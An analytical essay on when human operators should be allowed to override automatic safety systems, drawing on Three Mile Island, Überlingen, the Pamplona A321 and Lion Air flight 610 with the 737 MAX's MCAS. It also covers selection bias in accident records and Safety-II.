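The high-pressure injection (HPI) pumps at Three Mile Island were running as they should have been when Edward Frederick cut them back, so his override was a mistake even if critics of operator-error verdicts can excuse it. Someone who wants to take overrides out of human hands can accept everything the critics say about his gauge and training and still ask why he was allowed to override the pumps. This argument is about reliability rather than cause or blame, so showing that the operators were blameless does not answer it.

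### Why an excuse is not enough

In law, a justified act was the right thing to do, while an excused act was wrong but the person doesn't deserve blame for it. Bad instruments and bad training can excuse an override, but they aren't evidence that operators should have the power to override. That depends on how often their overrides are right and how much harm the wrong ones do.

A good excuse can even strengthen the case against discretion. Frederick's excuse is that he could not have known the reactor was losing water, but a person who can't tell what a plant is doing is badly placed to decide that its emergency pumps should stop. The rule that started the pumps depended only on a drop in pressure, not on anyone understanding the leak. Near Überlingen, the collision-avoidance system, TCAS, did not factor in the controller or the contradictory manuals, and its instruction to climb was correct.

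The critics can reply that the pumps and the operators relied on different information. The pumps responded to an accurate pressure reading, while the operators had learned to put the pressurizer level first, which was misleading. An automatic rule based on the level would have failed too. Some plants with Westinghouse reactors started emergency injection only when pressure and level were both low, and in April 1979 the NRC told them to start it on low pressure alone. During a leak like the one in Pennsylvania, the level would have stayed high and the pumps at those plants might not have started automatically. The accident is therefore evidence about the quality of the information at least as much as about the operators' judgment. That is less true of the next two hours, when the operators could also read the pressure and had time to question the contradiction.

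The automatic rule was also a human judgment, made years earlier by engineers who had time to calculate and colleagues to check their work. The accident was therefore a contest between the judgment of people at desks and that of people at a panel where a hundred alarms were going off. The people at desks will usually do better if they have foreseen the situation. But the same industry, with the same advantages, produced the light that misled the crew about the relief valve.

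Operators may look worse than they are because of the situations they have to handle. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island explained that a huge pipe break requires a response so fast that equipment has to provide it, while smaller accidents can develop slowly and may depend on people. The industry had concentrated on the huge breaks. Operators therefore had to use their judgment mostly in the situations engineers had thought about least, where an automatic rule might have been poor too.

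### The cases that inquiries miss

A safety system can be right or wrong, and an operator can override it or leave it in control. That gives four combinations.

| | Operator overrides | Operator leaves the system in control |
|---|---|---|
| System right | Three Mile Island, Überlingen, Staines, Colgan 3407 | A Japan Airlines captain who obeyed TCAS in 2001 |
| System wrong | An Airbus A321 near Pamplona in 2014 | Lion Air flight 610 in 2018 |

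Override disasters are accidents in which people overrode a correct system, so the people were wrong in every case. A collection of these accidents therefore doesn't show how often people are wrong to override a system, just as a list of drownings doesn't show how dangerous it is to swim.

An invented example shows how little the disasters reveal about human judgment. At each of two plants, a safety system activates 10,000 times over many years, 9,000 times correctly and 1,000 times wrongly. The operators at each plant override it 1,000 times, and five of those overrides end in disaster.

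| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrode a correct activation | 10 | 900 |
| Overrode a false activation | 990 | 100 |
| Left a correct activation alone | 8,990 | 8,100 |
| Left a false activation alone | 10 | 900 |

At Plant A, 99% of the overrides were right, and at Plant B only 10% were. The operators at Plant B overrode a tenth of the correct activations and a tenth of the false ones, so their choices were no better than chance. A wrong override at Plant A is hard to recover from, and five of its ten became disasters. Plant B has other defenses, which prevented disaster in all but five of its 900 wrong overrides. An investigator who sees only the five disasters at each plant can't tell which plant had the better operators.

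Even the full table isn't enough to decide whether operators should be allowed to override. Let *H* be the average harm from stopping a correct activation, and *F* the average harm avoided by stopping a false one.

- At Plant A, overrides do more good than harm if 990*F* is greater than 10*H*, which means that *H* must be less than 99 times *F*.
- At Plant B, they do more good than harm if 100*F* is greater than 900*H*, which means that *F* must be more than nine times *H*.

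So if a wrong override does 200 times as much harm as a false activation, even Plant A should remove the switch. The ratio could be that high for emergency pumps. The false injection at Salem in 1978 put some stress on a few nozzles, while the accident at Three Mile Island cost over a billion dollars. The ratio is much less likely to be that high for a device that pushes an airliner's nose down, since a pilot can kill everyone on board either by disabling the device when it is working correctly or by leaving it on when it is faulty.

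### When the automatic system was wrong

People often cite Qantas flight 72 as a case of pilots saving passengers from a computer. On October 7, 2008, the flight's Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet west of Australia when a faulty unit began sending false data to its flight computers, which abruptly lowered the nose. According to ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2009), an interim report by Australia's transport investigators, the captain pulled back on his sidestick. This seemed to do nothing at first, but then the aircraft responded and he recovered after losing 650 feet. Less than three minutes later, the nose dropped again. The two dives injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, and the crew diverted to the nearest suitable airfield.

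The pilots handled the emergency well, but "rescue" may be too strong a word. The ATSB's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), found that the faulty command behind the first dive lasted less than two seconds, and that the design flaw was very unlikely ever to have led to anything worse. The captain also pulled against the faulty function, without switching it off, until the computers responded to him again.

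A German-crewed A321 near Pamplona, Spain, is a better example. BFU's *Interim Report* (2015) describes how two of its three angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wings meet the air, froze during the climb on November 5, 2014. The flight computers normally relied on those two sensors. When the copilot disconnected the autopilot, the stall protection pushed the nose down until the aircraft was descending at about 4,000 feet a minute. About a minute into the dive, the computers rejected the only working sensor because its readings differed from those of the other two. The commander stopped the descent by pulling his sidestick all the way back, and had to keep it more than halfway back to stay level.

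The crew exchanged text messages with technicians on the ground. They tried switching off one data unit, which made no difference. Then, almost an hour after the dive began, they switched off another. This disabled the stall protection, the aircraft flew normally, and all 109 people landed safely. The manufacturer soon told other crews in this situation to use the same improvised override, switching off two data units, and the European regulator made the procedure mandatory.

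Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which lowered the nose when an angle-of-attack sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to stalling. On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees wrong. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* notes that the official inquiry listed nine contributing factors, including the decision to make MCAS rely on a single sensor.

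The crew tried to counter MCAS. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, the captain repeatedly used electric switches to move the stabilizer back, which kept the aircraft under control. He then handed over to the first officer. MCAS next moved the stabilizer by two units, and the first officer corrected only 0.2 of a unit. The force needed on the control column eventually reached 103 pounds, while airworthiness rules allow no more than 75 pounds in certification tests, even for a short two-handed pull. Neither pilot used the cutout switches that would have stopped MCAS, so the case belongs in the bottom right cell, though it fits imperfectly.

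Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would stop a malfunction by noticing the stabilizer moving and following the procedure for a runaway stabilizer, a known emergency. But FlightGlobal reports that the manuals and training did not mention MCAS. The inquiry, in findings reproduced by the aviation website AirInsight, called Boeing's reliance on crews to carry out the procedure from memory "inappropriate". The supposed reliability of the automatic system therefore depended partly on an estimate of the pilots' reliability, which turned out to be too high.

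Boeing also made a mistake similar to the one with the relief-valve light. It had intended every 737 MAX to warn the pilots if the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the software showed the warning only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had declined. Boeing discovered this after the aircraft entered service, decided it wasn't a safety problem, and left the correction for a later update.

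The MAX case is nearly the reverse of Staines. A rule against disabling a device that lowers the nose would probably have saved the Trident in 1972, if the crew had obeyed it, but would not have helped Lion Air flight 610. The opposite rule would have failed the Trident's crew instead. Pilots need a way to tell a true warning from a false one, and enough time to use it. The Trident's crew had perhaps 12 seconds, while the Lion Air crew had about ten minutes but very poor information.

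Overriding a faulty system is not always enough. In March 2019, the same type of sensor failure affected an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX. According to early findings summarized by KNKT, the crew used the cutout switches but then could not move the stabilizer by hand, and they lost control.

### The substitution test

The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault and landed safely. Fortune (2018) quoted Roger Cox, a retired American accident investigator and former airline pilot, who wanted to know why that crew had coped when the next had not. His question resembles a test that some employers use before disciplining someone.

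Neil Johnston, an aviation human-factors specialist, proposed the substitution test in 1995. It asks whether someone from the same line of work, with similar qualifications and experience, would probably have acted any differently from the operator, given how events looked at the time. If not, Johnston thought blame had no useful role. James Reason, who devised the scheme of active and latent failures, put the test into a flow chart for disciplinary decisions. The chart first deals with people who intended harm, were intoxicated or knowingly broke a workable rule. The test applies to everyone else, and Britain's National Health Service has used a version of the test for hospital staff.

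Judges can imagine whatever substitute operator they want, especially if they already know about the disaster. The Lion Air flights provided a real one. About eight minutes after take-off on the earlier flight, when MCAS had lowered the nose three times, the captain decided that he had a runaway stabilizer and used the cutout switches. He later switched the system back on, saw the nose start to drop again, and turned it off for the rest of the flight.

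The earlier crew handled the emergency better than the accident crew, which shows that a better response was possible, but not that most crews would have managed it. The earlier captain knew that engineers had just replaced the sensor, and an extra pilot in the cockpit told him that the aircraft was diving. The accident crew had no extra pilot and did not know about the previous day's emergency. Both crews had trouble holding their flight path. But the difference between them wasn't only luck. The first officer on flight 610 took about four minutes to find the checklist for unreliable airspeed, whose opening steps he should have known by heart, and his training records showed similar trouble.

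The test also has no threshold for how common a mistake must be to excuse the person who made it. If four crews in ten make the same mistake in a simulator, the mistake is common, but most crews avoid it. An employer might reasonably decide not to punish anyone for it, but that is a decision about how much skill to demand, which the test can't settle.

The test has a more serious weakness when a whole profession shares a bad habit. If every driver at a fuel depot overrides the overfill protection without looking at the sight glasses, a driver who does so passes easily. American courts met this problem in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugs that lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather forecasts, and neither did most of their competitors. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting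 something useful. Common practice is good evidence of what to expect from an individual, but the practice itself may be careless.

Frederick passes the test for his first decision because another crew, at Davis-Besse, also cut off HPI. The evidence that best protects him from blame also weakens the case for human discretion. If almost any trained operator would have done the same, then operators could not be trusted with that decision until their training changed.

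### Who records the overrides that work

To estimate how reliable operators are, someone would have to record every activation of a safety system, including those that caused no trouble. Each record would have to show whether anyone overrode the system, what the operators could see, what harm followed, and whether the system was right. An analyst should use the physical data to decide whether the system was right, because judging by the outcome would make the override at Davis-Besse look like a success.

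A complete record of this kind would be hard to find in any industry. American nuclear plants must report most unplanned starts of their emergency systems to the NRC, so it might be possible to build one from those reports. Aviation has useful partial records. For example, the European radar study of TCAS counted the instructions that pilots followed and those they didn't, but it did not establish which crews had a good reason to disobey.

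Boeing also gave the Lion Air investigators a list of 30 flights between 2001 and 2018 on which the stick shaker had activated. KNKT treated the earlier cases as false warnings. Twenty-one crews turned back, three diverted, five continued to their destinations, and nobody could determine what the remaining crew did. One of the five crews that continued pulled a circuit breaker to silence the shaker. That override was harmless, so no accident report would have included it.

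The list is too small to give a rate, and it also has a selection problem. Accident files leave out crews who survived, but this list's only 737 MAX flight is the one that landed safely. It omits flight 610, where the stick shaker was also active and the crew died.

Poor records of successful overrides can be dangerous. After the earlier Lion Air flight, the captain wrote in the maintenance log that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed and that a warning light had come on. He did not mention the stick shaker, which had been active for about 96 minutes, or the cutout switches, which were back in their normal position. The engineers therefore worked on the wrong problem. In a separate safety report, the captain wrote that the automatic trim had been running in the wrong direction. The airline's safety department acknowledged the report at about 8:30 the next morning, about two hours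 after flight 610 had crashed.

### Safety-II

Erik Hollnagel, one of the researchers who found that investigators tend to find what they look for, has argued that safety science should pay far more attention to how things usually go right. He calls this study Safety-II, and the usual effort to prevent accidents and incidents Safety-I. *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021), a review of sixty years of research on human error, reports that the two are meant to complement each other. Safety-II starts from the idea that people constantly adjust their work to changing conditions, and that these adjustments produce both good and bad results.

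For overrides, this is sound advice, because three of the four cells rarely lead to an inquiry. But success can be as misleading as failure. The captain of the earlier Lion Air flight was right to use the cutout switches, and other pilots could have learned from him. He also flew on for about an hour and a half with a stall warning active and no autopilot, a decision KNKT called highly unusual given what had happened to the stabilizer. Both decisions turned out well, so someone who studied the flight only as a success might recommend them both.

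Nancy Leveson, who treats safety as a problem of control, published a broader criticism, *Safety III*, in 2020. She argued that Hollnagel's Safety-I is a caricature, since safety engineers have long studied how systems work before anything goes wrong. She wanted engineers to design hazards out or control them, instead of depending so much on people's ability to adapt.

Leveson is right that the idea was not entirely new. Read and colleagues mention a 1963 study that observed ordinary train driving instead of only reviewing failures. Her preference for better design also fits the MAX, where a second sensor would have protected the aircraft much better than an adaptable pilot. But Boeing's engineers had analyzed MCAS in advance and were wrong about how pilots would respond to it. The flight from Denpasar showed what a real crew did, and the two pilots who took over the aircraft the next morning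 needed that information most.
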